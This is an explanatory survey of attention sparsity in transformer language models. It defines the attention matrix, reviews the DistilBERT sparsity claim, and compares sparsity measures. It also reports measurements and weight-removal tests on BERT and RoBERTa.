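# Attention Sparsity in Trained Language Models: How Many Weights Are Near Zero and How Far the Pattern Depends on the Input

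## What is an attention matrix, and what was observed in DistilBERT?

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a vector, a list of numbers. Attention is the operation that passes information between tokens. For each token, it computes non-negative weights over the tokens in the text. These weights determine how much each of those tokens contributes to the given token's next vector.

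Researchers often find that most of these weights are close to zero in trained models, and that the positions of the large ones vary with the text. Much of the interest in this is practical, because attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. If most weights contributed nothing, a good part of that computation would be wasted.

### How one head computes its weights

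Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the form of attention described here. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value, which are themselves vectors. To score how well the query of one token matches the key of another, the model takes their dot product (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results) and divides by the square root of the key's length, $d_k$. This score is the logit. The softmax function then turns all the logits of one query into weights: it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The output for the token is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole computation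 is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The softmax term is the attention matrix. It has one row per query and one column per key, and each entry is an attention weight.

Take the three tokens "the cat slept", with $d_k=4$. Suppose the query of "slept" is (2, 2, 0, 0) and the keys of the three tokens are (0, 0, 1, 1), (2, 2, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0). The dot products are 0, 8 and 2, and division by 2 gives the logits 0, 4 and 1. Since $e^0=1$, $e^4\approx54.6$ and $e^1\approx2.7$, with a sum of about 58.3, the weights are 0.017, 0.936 and 0.047. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5), the output for "slept" is about (0.25, 9.60), close to the value of "cat". With (0, 2, 2, 0) as the query of "the" and (0, 0, 4, 2) as the query of "cat", the full attention matrix looks like this:

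| Query | Weight on "the" | Weight on "cat" | Weight on "slept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| cat | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| slept | 0.017 | 0.936 | 0.047 |

The learned matrices stay the same from one sentence to the next, but the attention matrix changes because each logit is computed from a query and a key, which both depend on the token vectors. The formula therefore makes attention depend on the input, but the extent of that dependence has to be measured.

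A transformer layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The layer joins the heads' outputs, runs each token's vector through a small network, and passes the vectors to the next layer. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "cat" also contains information from other tokens, so a large weight on that position applies to that information as well as to the word itself.

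The original transformer was a translation system with two halves, an encoder and a decoder. In the encoder, every token can attend to every other token. The decoder produces text one token at a time, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Many later models keep just one half. BERT and DistilBERT are encoders, while GPT and Llama models are decoders. A decoder enforces its restriction with a causal mask, which sets the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are exactly zero. In the example, the mask would leave "the" with a weight of 1 on itself and "cat" with 0.881 on "the" and 0.119 on itself, while the row for "slept" would not change. Three of the nine weights would then be zero, and in a long text the share of zeros approaches half. Because these zeros come from the model's design, they have to be excluded when measuring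 how sparse a decoder's learned attention is.

### DistilBERT

*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) presents a smaller and faster version of BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018. It was made by knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the behaviour of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT, and 66 million parameters against 110 million for the standard BERT. Its layers started as copies of every second BERT layer, and it was then trained on the same text as BERT, English Wikipedia and a corpus of books. The training objective penalised the student for departing from the teacher's predicted probabilities, for guessing hidden words wrongly, and for producing internal vectors that pointed in different directions from the teacher's. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's score on GLUE, a set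 of nine language tasks (77.0 against 79.5), and ran 60% faster.

According to Hugging Face's *DistilBERT* documentation, the model has six layers with 12 heads each, so every input produces 72 attention matrices. At the maximum length of 512 tokens, each matrix has 262,144 entries, for a total of nearly 19 million attention weights per input. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also adds a classifier token at the start of each text and a separator token at the end, and both take part in attention like any other token.

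None of the three training penalties compares the student's attention matrices with the teacher's, so a finding about DistilBERT's attention may not hold for BERT's, although the copied layers make a resemblance likely. The closest measurement is for a different pair of models. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared the decoder GPT-2 with its six-layer student DistilGPT-2 on 1,000 short stories. Attention was about equally concentrated in the two, with an average entropy of 2.00 bits in the teacher and 2.09 in the student (an even split over four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits). With layers paired by relative depth, the matrices of matched heads had a mean cosine similarity of 0.894, where 1 means identical patterns, and the lowest value was 0.610.

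Heads with similar attention patterns did not always have similar functions. When completing a sentence with one of two names, the teacher, GPT-2, chose the right name in 94.8% of cases and the student, DistilGPT-2, in 35.2%. Some student heads had attention patterns that correlated fairly well with those of the teacher heads responsible for the choice, but none singled out the right name as the teacher's heads did.

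### The observation of 2021

Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021) open *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* with a figure of attention matrices from the trained DistilBERT. Each column shows one randomly chosen head's matrices for different, randomly sampled sentences. They conclude that the matrices are sparse, meaning that most entries are near zero, and "dynamic", meaning that the pattern of large entries changes with the input while the trained weights stay fixed. They use both properties as assumptions in a theorem about how long the query and key vectors must be for one fixed head to approximate any sparse matrix, given a suitable input.

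The figure shows only a handful of matrices, so it is weak evidence. Likhosherstov and colleagues set no threshold for counting a weight as near zero, and they did not count the weights, measure how much a matrix changes from one sentence to the next, or name the corpus. They chose the heads and sentences at random, which rules out a selection of the most striking examples, but a small random sample can easily miss a minority of heads that behave differently. If 14 of the 72 heads spread their attention widely, ten heads drawn at random would miss all 14 about one time in ten. The paper's quantitative experiments use artificial matrices with one or two nonzero entries per row, not a trained model.

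Pictures of attention can also be misread, because how sparse a matrix looks depends partly on how it is drawn. To display their artificial matrices, Likhosherstov and colleagues replaced each eight-by-eight block of entries with its largest value and capped the entries at 0.05. That is a reasonable way to make isolated large entries visible, but the same matrices would look different on another scale.

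The pattern in an attention matrix can also move between inputs when the head's rule stays the same. For example, a head that always attends to the separator at the end of the text produces a bright vertical stripe in column 12 for a 12-token sentence and in column 30 for a 30-token sentence.

*On the Expressive Flexibility of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller, 2023), the later version of the paper, keeps the DistilBERT figure but adds no measurements of trained models. The main text's only numbers for a real model are BERT's query length of 64 and input length of 512. The paper does add a proof that deciding whether a head can approximate a given pattern is, in general, computationally intractable (NP-hard). Its wording is also more cautious. The figure's caption now concludes only that the matrices "tend to be sparse", without mentioning the input, and the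 introduction no longer lists "dynamic" as a separate assumption, though the abstract still mentions both sparsity and dependence on the input.

Sparse attention had been reported before 2021, and in models other than DistilBERT. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) cites earlier work for the statement that trained attention matrices are often very sparse for most inputs. *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers* (2021) gives counts, with most heads focusing strongly on fewer than ten tokens on average. A figure in *Transformer Acceleration with Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2021) shows sparse patterns that differ between inputs and between heads in a plain transformer that classifies long texts. *MTraining* (2025), which presents a system for training models on very long inputs, calls the dynamic sparsity of attention "well-documented".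 The DistilBERT figure is best taken as an illustration of a pattern that many researchers have reported, and the evidence for that pattern has to come from measurements.

### What "sparse and dynamic" can mean

In mathematics, a sparse matrix is one with many entries equal to zero. Attention matrices do not meet that definition, apart from the entries that a mask removes. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (Correia, Niculae and Martins, 2019) explains that softmax weights are proportional to exponentials, which are never zero. *AdaSplash-2* (2026) likewise describes softmax attention as "inherently dense".

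Correia and colleagues replaced softmax with a family of functions called entmax, which subtract a threshold from the scores and set everything below it to zero. One of these functions, sparsemax, turns the example's logits of 0, 4 and 1 into weights of 0, 1 and 0, where softmax gives 0.017, 0.936 and 0.047. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a softmax model can only be approximately sparse, and measuring its sparsity requires a cutoff for "nearly zero". The cutoff is harder to choose because the average weight falls as the text gets longer. In a row of 500 tokens it is always 0.002, so even a head that spreads its attention evenly has only small weights.

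The phrase "sparse and dynamic" also runs together four claims that need different evidence:

- Most attention weights are small.
- The model can do without the small weights.
- The support, meaning the set of keys that count as attended, moves when the input changes.
- The model needs the support to move.

Even if a count shows that most weights are small, they may not be dispensable, because many small weights can add up to a large share of the attention. In *Beyond Sparse Weights*, Yang and Li (2026) analyzed a case where the logits are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The number of weights above a suitable threshold grows only logarithmically with the text's length, so the matrix for a long text looks very sparse. Yet about 61% of the tokens are needed to account for 90% of the attention.

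The effect of a small weight also depends on the value vector it multiplies. In the example, "slept" puts a weight of 0.047 on itself, and with the value (5, 5) this adds 0.23 to each number in the output. With the value (100, 100), the same weight would add 4.7. Yang and Li also point out that the contributions of omitted tokens can cancel one another, so that little is lost, and that omitting tokens improves performance on some tasks. This can happen in a retrieval task, where one token holds the answer and the rest are noise. To find out whether the small weights are dispensable, researchers have to remove them and check how this changes the model's output and performance. Likhosherstov and colleagues did not try this on DistilBERT.

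Sparsity is also separate from how much a head's attention pattern changes with the input. A head that always attends to the previous token is extremely sparse, and its pattern is the same for every text. Another head might spread its attention over half the sentence and shift the emphasis with every new input. Likhosherstov and colleagues gave machine translation as an example of sparsity, where an output word usually depends on a short stretch of text near the word it translates. A fixed window around each position could capture much of that dependence, whatever the content.

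Even if a head's support clearly changes with the input, the model may not need that change. The change might come from differences between token vectors that have little effect on the final prediction, or other heads might supply the same information. Displaying more attention matrices cannot settle this, but holding a head's pattern fixed across inputs and measuring how much performance the model loses would test it.

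## How is attention sparsity measured?

Any figure for attention sparsity rests on a choice of what to count. Some researchers count the small weights, some count the keys that hold most of the attention, and others compress the whole row into a single index. These measures can disagree widely about the same row. Take a query that can attend to eight keys, with its weights sorted from largest to smallest:

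0.70, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01, 0.006, 0.004

In the formulas below, $L$ is the number of keys, $A_j$ is the weight on key $j$, and $A_{(r)}$ is the $r$-th largest weight.

### Counting small weights

Count sparsity is the share of weights below a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$S(\varepsilon)=\frac{\#\{j: A_j<\varepsilon\}}{L}$$

Six of the eight weights are below 0.1, so count sparsity at that threshold is 75%. At 0.01 it is 25%, and at 0.001 it is zero. Ties also matter in a row this short, because counting weights equal to the threshold would raise the sparsity at 0.01 from 25% to 37.5%.

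The count doesn't measure how much attention the small weights hold in total. Here the six weights below 0.1 add up to 0.18, but in a long row the small weights can hold nearly all of the attention. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 2,000 keys, every weight is 0.0005. At a threshold of 0.001, that row counts as 100% sparse, even though its attention is as spread out as possible.

Some thresholds in use are high enough to count evenly spread attention as sparse. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured decoders on texts of 8,192 tokens with thresholds of $10^{-3}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$. If a head attended evenly to all the tokens it could see, 98.5% of its weights would fall below $10^{-3}$. The two lower thresholds avoid this problem because an equal share is still $1.2\times10^{-4}$ in the longest row. The paper compared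 models on texts of the same length, so its ranking of them may well hold at $10^{-3}$ too, but the percentages at that threshold are hard to interpret.

A threshold should be compared with $1/L$, the weight each of $L$ keys would get in an even split. It must be well below $1/L$ to show that many weights are near zero. Yang and Li point out that it must be between $1/L$ and the row's largest weight to show that only a few weights are large. *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers* reports the share of weights below $10^{-8}$ in each row, and separately tests the effect of setting weights below $10^{-3}$ to zero. In a 500-token text, $1/L$ is 0.002, which is 200,000 times the first threshold and twice the second.

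One remedy is to set the threshold as a fraction of the equal share, $1/L$. At a tenth of $1/L$, which is 0.0125 in the example, count sparsity is 37.5%, and an even row scores zero at any length. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Sparse Attention Based on Cumulative Energy Filtering*, tie a cutoff to the equal share to decide which blocks of keys a video-generation model can skip. For a model with 75,600 tokens and blocks of 128, their recommended setting is about 1.5 times a block's equal share. A cutoff that high brings back the original difficulty when used to measure sparsity. If one of 2,000 keys has a weight of 0.5 and the others share the rest evenly, 1,999 keys fall below $1/L$ but together hold half the attention.

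The other common cutoff is a fraction of the row's largest weight. Yang and Li count the weights above 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 times the largest, which gives one, three and four keys in the example. The ratio of two weights in a row is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits, so a weight above a tenth of the largest has a logit within 2.3 of the top one. An even row again has zero sparsity, because all its weights equal the largest.

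Relative thresholds still do not measure how much attention the small weights add up to. In a row with 0.05 on one key and the remaining 0.95 spread evenly over 1,000 others, each of the others has less than 2% of the largest weight. Only one key passes any of the three cutoffs, yet the other keys receive 95% of the attention. Li and colleagues make a similar objection to sparse-attention methods that use a fixed fraction of the largest weight as the cutoff. They argue that no single fraction suits every row, because the best one depends on how the weights are distributed.

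No threshold is needed if the model produces attention weights that are exactly zero. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) replaces softmax with a function that produces exact zeros and reports the percentage of weights that are zero. These percentages are not comparable with the share of weights below a threshold in a softmax model.

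### Counting the keys that hold most of the attention

Coverage measures start from the large weights. The number of keys needed to reach a target share $\tau$ of the row's attention is

$$K(\tau)=\min\Big\{k:\sum_{r=1}^{k}A_{(r)}\ge\tau\Big\}$$

In the example, one key covers 50% of the attention weight, three cover 90% and four cover 95%. Coverage can also be measured for a fixed $k$ by adding up the $k$ largest weights. The top three keys have a coverage of 0.90 and leave a tail mass of 0.10. The even row over 2,000 keys, which looked fully sparse at a threshold of 0.001, needs 1,800 keys for 90% coverage.

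The number of keys counted can depend heavily on the coverage target. A row with a weight of 0.90 on one key and 0.0001 on each of 1,000 others needs one key to reach 90% coverage and 501 to reach 95%. Most heads in BERT and RoBERTa focus on fewer than ten tokens on average, but this finding uses a 50% target, so it doesn't show how widely the other half of the attention is spread.

Row length affects these measures too. *Token Radius Attention for Efficient Video Generation* (2026) divides $K(\tau)$ by the number of keys to get a "retained density", which is 3/8, or 37.5%, for the example at 90%. The density shows how much computation an ideal selection of keys could save, while $K$ itself shows whether the head attends mainly to a few tokens. Coverage at a fixed $k$ is the hardest to compare across lengths, because 64 keys are all of a 64-token row but 0.8% of an 8,000-token row. In a decoder,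 the first $k$ rows always reach 100% because they have at most $k$ keys.

To describe a whole head, researchers have to combine its rows. *SampleAttention* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) defines a "sparsity degree" as the largest share of entries that can be dropped while every row keeps at least a target share of its attention, such as 95%. *Training-free and Adaptive Sparse Attention for Efficient Long Video Generation* (2025) instead uses "recall", the share of the whole matrix's attention that is kept. Recall is more lenient. If nine of ten rows stay complete and the tenth loses everything, recall is still 90%, but the sparsity degree doesn't allow this selection because the tenth row misses its target.

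Coverage has a direct link to the head's output, which the count lacks. As Zhu and colleagues show, if the absolute entries of every value vector add up to at most $R$, dropping keys with a tail mass of $t$ changes the output by at most $tR$. That is a worst case, and a spread-out row usually does better. Assuming that the values are independent random draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to 1, Li and colleagues derive the variance of the error:

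$$\sigma^2\left[\sum_{\text{dropped}}A_j^2+\Big(\frac{t}{1-t}\Big)^2\sum_{\text{kept}}A_j^2\right]$$

Dropping the last five keys of the example gives a typical error of about $0.10\,\sigma$. Dropping 100 keys from an even row of 1,000 removes the same tail mass of 0.10, but the typical error is only about $0.01\,\sigma$ because the many small contributions average out. Two rows with equal coverage can therefore have very different errors.

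### Entropy and the effective number of keys

Entropy uses every weight and needs neither a threshold nor a target:

$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{L}A_j\ln A_j,\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=e^{H}$$

If a row spreads its attention evenly over $n$ keys and gives nothing to the rest, $H=\ln n$ and $N_{\text{eff}}=e^H=n$, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ is an effective number of keys. The example has an entropy of 1.06 and an effective number of 2.9. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 1.53 bits and the effective number is $2^H$, which is still 2.9.

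A row with an effective number near three can need far more than three keys to cover most of its weight. The row with 0.90 on one key and 0.0001 on each of 1,000 others has an effective number of 2.8, slightly lower than the example's, but it needs 501 keys for 95% coverage, while the example needs four. In practice the two measures may track each other well. *Token Radius Attention for Efficient Video Generation* found a nearly straight-line relation between entropy and the logarithm of retained density in one video model, with an $R^2$ of 0.940 to 0.966 (1 would be a perfect fit). The relation may not be as tight in language models and has to be checked for each one.

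Because a longer row allows a higher entropy, some researchers divide $H$ by its maximum, $\ln L$. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for each row of GPT-2, using the number of tokens visible in that row. Huang and colleagues call attention dispersive if this ratio tends to 1 as the text grows, and non-dispersive if it tends to 0. Dividing by $\ln L$ makes rows of different lengths comparable only on a logarithmic scale. The eight-key example scores 0.51, and a row that spreads evenly over 100 of 10,000 keys scores almost the same, 0.50, although that row uses 1% of its keys and the example's effective number is more than a third of its keys.

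### The Gini and Hoyer indices

Sparsity is an old subject in signal processing, and Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, set out six properties that a good index should have. Most of them come from the study of wealth inequality, which explains the names:

- Robin Hood: moving some weight from a larger entry to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity.
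- Scaling: multiplying every entry by the same positive number leaves sparsity unchanged.
- Rising Tide: adding the same amount to every entry lowers sparsity, unless the entries are all equal.
- Cloning: joining the row to an exact copy of itself leaves sparsity unchanged.
- Bill Gates: once an entry is large enough, making it larger still raises sparsity.
- Babies: adding entries of zero raises sparsity.

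Of the 15 measures that Hurley and Rickard compared, only the Gini index has all six properties. The Hoyer index comes second and fails only Cloning. A count with a fixed threshold has just one, Babies. With the weights sorted from largest to smallest and adding up to 1, the formulas are

$$\text{Gini}=1-\frac{2}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\Big(r-\tfrac12\Big)A_{(r)},\qquad \text{Hoyer}=\frac{\sqrt{L}-1/\sqrt{\sum_j A_j^2}}{\sqrt{L}-1}$$

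The Gini coefficient and the Hoyer measure are both zero when a row spreads its attention weight evenly across the keys. When one key receives all the weight, Hoyer is 1 and Gini is $1-1/L$, where $L$ is the number of keys, or 0.875 for eight keys. The example row scores 0.709 on Gini and 0.784 on Hoyer.

Of the six properties, scaling hardly matters for attention, because softmax rows always add up to 1. The Robin Hood test matters more, because counts can miss a shift of weight from a high-weight key to a lower-weight one. If 0.20 moves from the first key to the second, the example becomes 0.50, 0.32, 0.08 and so on. Count sparsity at 0.1 stays at 75%, and 90% coverage still takes three keys, but Gini falls from 0.709 to 0.659 and the effective number of keys rises from 2.9 to 3.6.

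The cloning criterion is more debatable, as Hurley and Rickard concede. If the text doubles in length and the head attends to twice as many keys, Gini stays the same, Hoyer falls from 0.784 to 0.676, and the effective number of keys doubles. Gini is better for measuring the share of keys in use, and the effective number for counting them. Hurley and Rickard also report that Shannon entropy meets none of their criteria, but they computed it from squared or unnormalized entries. The entropy of attention weights does pass the Robin Hood test.

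In long rows, Gini barely distinguishes between very sparse heads. With 10,000 keys, a head that attends evenly to 3 of them scores 0.9997, and one that attends evenly to 30 scores 0.997. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) chose Gini over entropy because Gini values already lie between 0 and 1, which makes them easy to combine with other scores.

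Here are the measures for the example and for two even rows:

| Measure | Example, 8 keys | Even row, 8 keys | Even row, 2,000 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count sparsity at 0.1 | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Count sparsity at 0.01 | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Count sparsity at 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Share below a tenth of $1/L$ | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Share below a tenth of the largest weight | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
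| Keys for 50% coverage | 1 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Keys for 90% coverage | 3 | 8 | 1,800 |
| Keys for 95% coverage | 4 | 8 | 1,900 |
| Coverage of the top 3 keys | 90% | 37.5% | 0.15% |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 1.06 | 2.08 | 7.60 |
| Effective number of keys | 2.9 | 8 | 2,000 |
| Gini | 0.709 | 0 | 0 |
| Hoyer | 0.784 | 0 | 0 |

### Masked entries and averages

Even a sound measure of sparsity can mislead if it counts masked or padded entries. In a long text, the zeros from a decoder's causal mask make up nearly half of the $L^2$ entries. If they are counted, a head with 60% of its visible weights near zero appears to be 80% sparse. Muhtar and colleagues' formula for count sparsity divides by all $L^2$ entries. On their texts of 8,192 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly would therefore score 50% at the threshold of $10^{-4}$, even though none of its visible weights fall below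 it. Zhu and colleagues divide by half of $L^2$, which excludes the masked half. Encoders have a similar problem when researchers pad short texts to a common length, since the padding also gets weights of zero.

Masked zeros change the general indices but not entropy or the number of keys needed for coverage. Adding eight zeros to the example raises its Gini index from 0.709 to 0.855, as the Babies criterion requires.

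The mask also makes a decoder's rows unequal in length. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row looks perfectly concentrated in every head, and an average over all rows mixes short rows like this with rows of thousands of keys. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) avoids this by measuring only the last token's row, partly to save computation. That row covers the whole text, but attention may be distributed differently in other tokens' rows.

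Averaging attention matrices before measuring them hides sparsity. Suppose ten heads each put all their attention on one key, a different key for each head. Every head has an effective number of one, but the average of their rows has 0.1 on each of ten keys and an effective number of ten. The same happens when averaging one head over ten inputs if it attends to a single key in each input and the key is different each time. The entropy of the averaged row is never lower than the mean entropy of the separate rows, and the gap grows with the differences between the rows.

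*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) averages the attention of all heads in a layer before computing the entropy for each generated token. This may be enough to compare tokens, but it cannot show how concentrated individual heads are. Muhtar and colleagues computed sparsity and entropy separately for each head, but the attention maps they show are averages over 100 texts. They also raised the weights to the power of 0.2 for display, so a weight of 0.001 appears at a quarter of full brightness.

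The order of operations matters even after each row has its own score. If one head has an effective number of 1 and another has 100, their mean is 50.5, but averaging their entropies and then taking the exponential gives 10.

### What a report of attention sparsity has to state

For others to compare a sparsity figure with their own, they need to know:

- The model, the layers and heads, the type of text and its length in tokens.
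- The exact measure, including the threshold, coverage target or base of the logarithm. A fixed threshold should come with the value of $1/L$.
- Which rows and entries the figure covers, and whether masked entries and padding are among them.
- Whether the figure includes attention sinks, the tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever the text says. In *Contribution Weights* (2026), the average attention entropy of LLaMA-8B is 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it.
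- What the researchers averaged, and whether they did so before or after computing the measure. A mean should come with some indication of the spread across heads, since a few diffuse heads can disappear in it.
- The numerical precision, if the threshold is very low. In the 16-bit half-precision format, weights below about $3\times10^{-8}$ round to zero, so a threshold of $10^{-8}$ would partly measure rounding. Yang and Li recomputed the logits in 32-bit precision.

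The most informative figure to add to a count of near-zero weights is the number of keys needed to cover 90% or 95% of a row's total weight, reported with the row length. In a long text, almost any distribution is compatible with 95% of weights being below 0.001. If the median row needs 12 of 4,000 visible keys for 95% coverage, however, then at least half the rows concentrate 95% of their weight on 12 or fewer keys.

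## How sparse is attention in BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT?

Researchers first measured attention sparsity in models that read short texts. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and many of the test inputs were single sentences. In the most detailed of these early studies, *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers*, Ji, Jain and colleagues (2021) examined BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text. They report the counts and the removal test that the DistilBERT figure lacks.

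### How the weights are distributed

Ji and colleagues plotted a histogram of the weights in each row of a head, on a logarithmic scale starting at $10^{-8}$. In most heads the weights were roughly lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. This shape is expected when the logits in a row are roughly normally distributed, because each weight is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its logit. Most weights in such a row are small, but they shrink gradually, with no gap between attended keys and the rest.

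Some heads were much sparser, with 80 to 100% of the weights in most rows below $10^{-8}$. In one RoBERTa head, 96% of the rows had at least 90% of their weights below that threshold. If the largest weight in a row is close to 1, a weight under $10^{-8}$ has a logit more than 18 below the largest logit. Padding cannot explain why these heads differ from the others, because it would add the same number of zeros to every head.

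Sparsity also varied between the rows of a single head. In 18 of RoBERTa's 144 heads and two of BERT's, a small group of tokens had rows with a clearly different distribution from the rest. These tokens were mostly punctuation marks, function words such as "and", and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Their rows were sparser than the remaining rows in some heads and less sparse in others, so a single sparsity figure for a head can combine two different groups of rows.

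### How many keys hold most of the attention

Ji and colleagues counted how many of the largest weights in each row add up to 0.5, and found that most heads focus on fewer than ten tokens. More than half of the first-layer heads, though, needed more than ten on average. The results were similar for BERT and RoBERTa, and for models before and after fine-tuning (further training) on question answering.

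A year earlier, Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, had used a stricter target of 90%. Their paper shows that attention is mathematically the same operation as retrieval from a type of associative memory called a modern Hopfield network. A head that attends to one key retrieves a single stored pattern, while a head that attends to many keys retrieves an average of them. To find out which of these BERT's heads do, they took the median number of keys needed for 90% coverage in each head and sorted the heads into four classes:

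| Share of keys needed for 90% coverage | Number of keys at 512 tokens | Where these heads are common in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | More than 256 | First layer |
| 1/8 to 1/2 | 65 to 256 | Layers 3 to 5 |
| 1/32 to 1/8 | 17 to 64 | Last layers |
| Up to 1/32 | 16 or fewer | Layers 6 to 8 |

By this measure, many BERT heads are not very sparse. In the first two classes, it takes at least an eighth of the text to account for 90% of a head's attention, and Ramsauer and colleagues describe heads in the top class as averaging over a very large number of tokens.

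The two results are compatible, because a lognormal row has a long tail. If the logits in a long row are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of keys needed for a coverage of $\tau$ is about

$$1-\Phi\big(\sigma-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=1$ and $\tau=0.9$, this gives the 61% that Yang and Li found for random logits. For ten keys to hold half the attention in a 512-token row, $\sigma$ has to be about 2.1. The same row then needs about 110 keys for 90% coverage, which puts it in the second class of the table. Real rows only roughly follow this distribution, but the calculation shows how a head can focus half of its attention on a few tokens and still spread the other half over a hundred.

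Ramsauer and colleagues also tracked a smaller BERT during training on texts of 128 tokens. Many heads in the middle layers moved into the most concentrated class after about 9,000 to 10,000 of the 1.45 million training steps, as the model's error dropped substantially. Heads in this class changed very little for the rest of training. The timing suggests that concentrated attention may be useful to the model, but the paper leaves open whether it is an artefact, possibly a harmful one.

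### When a model can learn exact zeros

Softmax never produces exact zeros, so a trained BERT can't be used to measure how sparse its attention would be if exact zeros were possible. Correia and colleagues tested this in 2019 on translation models by replacing softmax with entmax functions. Each head had its own parameter $\alpha$, which the model learned along with its other weights. $\alpha$ ranges from 1 (softmax) to 2 (sparsemax).

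Not all of the models' heads became sparse. In the encoder of the English-to-German model, the learned values of $\alpha$ formed two groups, one close to 2 and one between 1 and 1.5. The decoder's values formed a single group, and its attention was generally denser. Many rows had no zeros, although every head could produce them. Correia and colleagues took this as a sign that an entirely sparse transformer may not be the best design. They also suggested that the decoder has more nonzero weights because it can attend only to earlier tokens and so has fewer to choose from.

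Most heads became denser at the start of training. After about a thousand steps, some of them began to get sparser, including one encoder head whose $\alpha$ fell to about 1.3 and then rose to near 2. The models with a learned $\alpha$ scored 0.1 to 0.9 BLEU points higher than the softmax models on all four language pairs. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.

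The number of nonzero weights is a poor guide to how widely a head attends, because a row without zeros can still be highly concentrated. In one of the densest heads, with $\alpha=1.05$, the question mark at the end of the sentence received 99.5% of the attention on average when the query was a question word. The experiment shows that heads trained together can end up with very different levels of sparsity, which is consistent with the variety in BERT. However, its models were trained from scratch for translation, so its densities do not apply to BERT.

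### Removing small weights without retraining

To find out whether trained models need their small weights, Ji and colleagues set every weight below a threshold to zero and ran the models without any retraining. They raised the threshold step by step and recorded both the share of weights removed and the performance on three tasks:

- Question answering, with BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs (10,570 test questions).
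- Sentiment analysis, with RoBERTa fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (872 sentences).
- Masked-word prediction, the task on which both models were originally trained (480 Wikipedia paragraphs).

Removing about 80% of the attention weights lowered the models' performance by 0.1 to 1.3%. On masked-word prediction, BERT kept 99.9% of its original performance with 87% of the weights removed. RoBERTa's performance fell more on sentiment analysis than on the other tasks.

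Sentiment analysis may be more sensitive partly because its texts are short. The test sentences average about 21 tokens, so removing 80% of the weights leaves only about four per row. A SQuAD input contains a whole paragraph as well as the question, so removing the same percentage leaves many more. The difference between the tasks might shrink if the comparison kept the same number of keys per row for both.

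The small weights may have been dispensable because together they held little attention. Removing 80% of the weights meant removing those below about 0.001. In a 100-token row, 80 weights below 0.001 can hold at most 8% of the attention. In a 512-token row, the limit for 80% of the weights is about 41%, though the actual share would usually be lower. Ji and colleagues did not report how much attention they removed, so it is unclear how demanding the test was.

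A fixed threshold also removes fewer weights from heads that spread their attention widely. Even at 512 tokens, an equal share of attention is nearly twice the threshold of 0.001, so a head with perfectly even attention loses no weights. Most of the removed weights must have come from more concentrated rows, so the result does not mean that every head can do without 80% of its weights.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic N:M Fine-grained Structured Sparse Attention Mechanism*, removed a fixed share of the weights instead. They fine-tuned BERT-large on SQuAD with full attention. Then, without further training, they kept only the larger of every two adjacent logits in each row, or the two largest of every four, a pattern that some graphics processors can compute quickly. The model's F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, fell from 93.17 to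 92.86 with the first rule and to 93.00 with the second. Both drops are close to the measurement uncertainty of about 0.2 to 0.3 points.

This rule removes half the weights in every head, including the diffuse ones, and it sometimes discards a large weight because the one next to it is larger. Chen and colleagues derived how much attention it keeps when the logits are independent and normally distributed. For a standard deviation of 1, keeping the larger of each pair retains 76% of the attention on average. Keeping the largest half of the row would retain 84%, and keeping a fixed half chosen without regard to the weights would retain 50%. At the standard deviation of 2.1 from the earlier example, keeping the larger of each pair retains about 93% and keeping the largest half about 98%, while the fixed half still retains 50%.

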